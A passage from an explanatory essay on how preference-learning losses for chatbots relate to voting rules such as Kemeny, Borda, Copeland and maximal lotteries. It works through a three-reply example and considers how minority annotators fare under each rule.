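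An and colleagues propose two losses that are meant to follow majorities. One is the sigmoid loss from the experiments on wrong labels, with an adjustable steepness. The steeper it is, the closer it comes to counting the labels that the model contradicts, so the best scores approach the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. With 100 votes on each pair of replies, the order A, B, C contradicts 80 votes and the order B, A, C contradicts 100, so A wins. A developer who picks the sigmoid loss because it resists wrong labels may also be choosing majority rule, perhaps unknowingly.

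The other is a "soft Copeland" loss, but the proof that it follows the majority covers only one pair at a time. In simulations with five to nine options and free scores, both losses generally followed majorities more closely than the logistic loss did. An and colleagues didn't test the hinge loss.

### Broad acceptability or majority rule

The best argument for the Borda rule is that it favors responses that many people find acceptable. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise to which no group strongly objects. They also give the classic criticism that the rule can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. For example, a reply written to offend nobody may offer little to someone who finds comfort in their faith.

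Supporters of majority rule can point out that most people prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* calls the Borda result for this pattern of votes counterintuitive. B also wins only because annotators saw C. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40, even though adding C changes nobody's opinion of A or B.

The chatbot usually writes the responses that annotators compare, so the winner under the Borda rule partly depends on what the chatbot already tended to write. If it mostly writes secular replies, the comparisons will include many clumsy ones, and each raises B's average. If the third reply had been a clumsier version of A instead, A would have won easily.

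Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. Its guarantee assumes that vote shares change only gradually between similar responses, so people should split almost evenly between near-copies. People don't split that way between B and C, and B would still win even if the two together counted only as much as A.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. As in the Pell Grants example, the same votes could come from a population that would be more satisfied with A on average or from one that would be more satisfied with B.

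A developer who doesn't know which case applies might want the rule with the smaller worst-case loss. Halpern and colleagues compare two rules, assuming that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own scores. One rule picks the Borda winner. The other is a maximal lottery, a random choice among responses that no other random choice beats on average. For the three replies, the lottery always picks A, and when majorities form a cycle it mixes the responses in the cycle. If annotators choose very consistently, the worst-case loss of average satisfaction, measured as a ratio, is at least about twice as large for the Borda winner as for the lottery. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee much better than the lottery. This result supports siding with the majority to limit the worst-case loss, but it doesn't show that A is the better reply for these annotators.

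How badly a minority fares depends largely on whether the same people keep losing. If the same 60% of annotators always agree, they decide every prompt under majority rule, and the other 40% may get their least favorite reply each time. The Borda rule gives those 40% some influence, but only if the responses being compared include a possible compromise. With only two responses, such as the necklace answers, both rules give the same result, and the long answer loses by seven votes to three. A reply that 30% of people rank first and everyone else ranks last also loses under both rules, however many alternatives there are. People who want such a reply will get it reliably only if developers give up the single score, for example by training separate models for separate groups.
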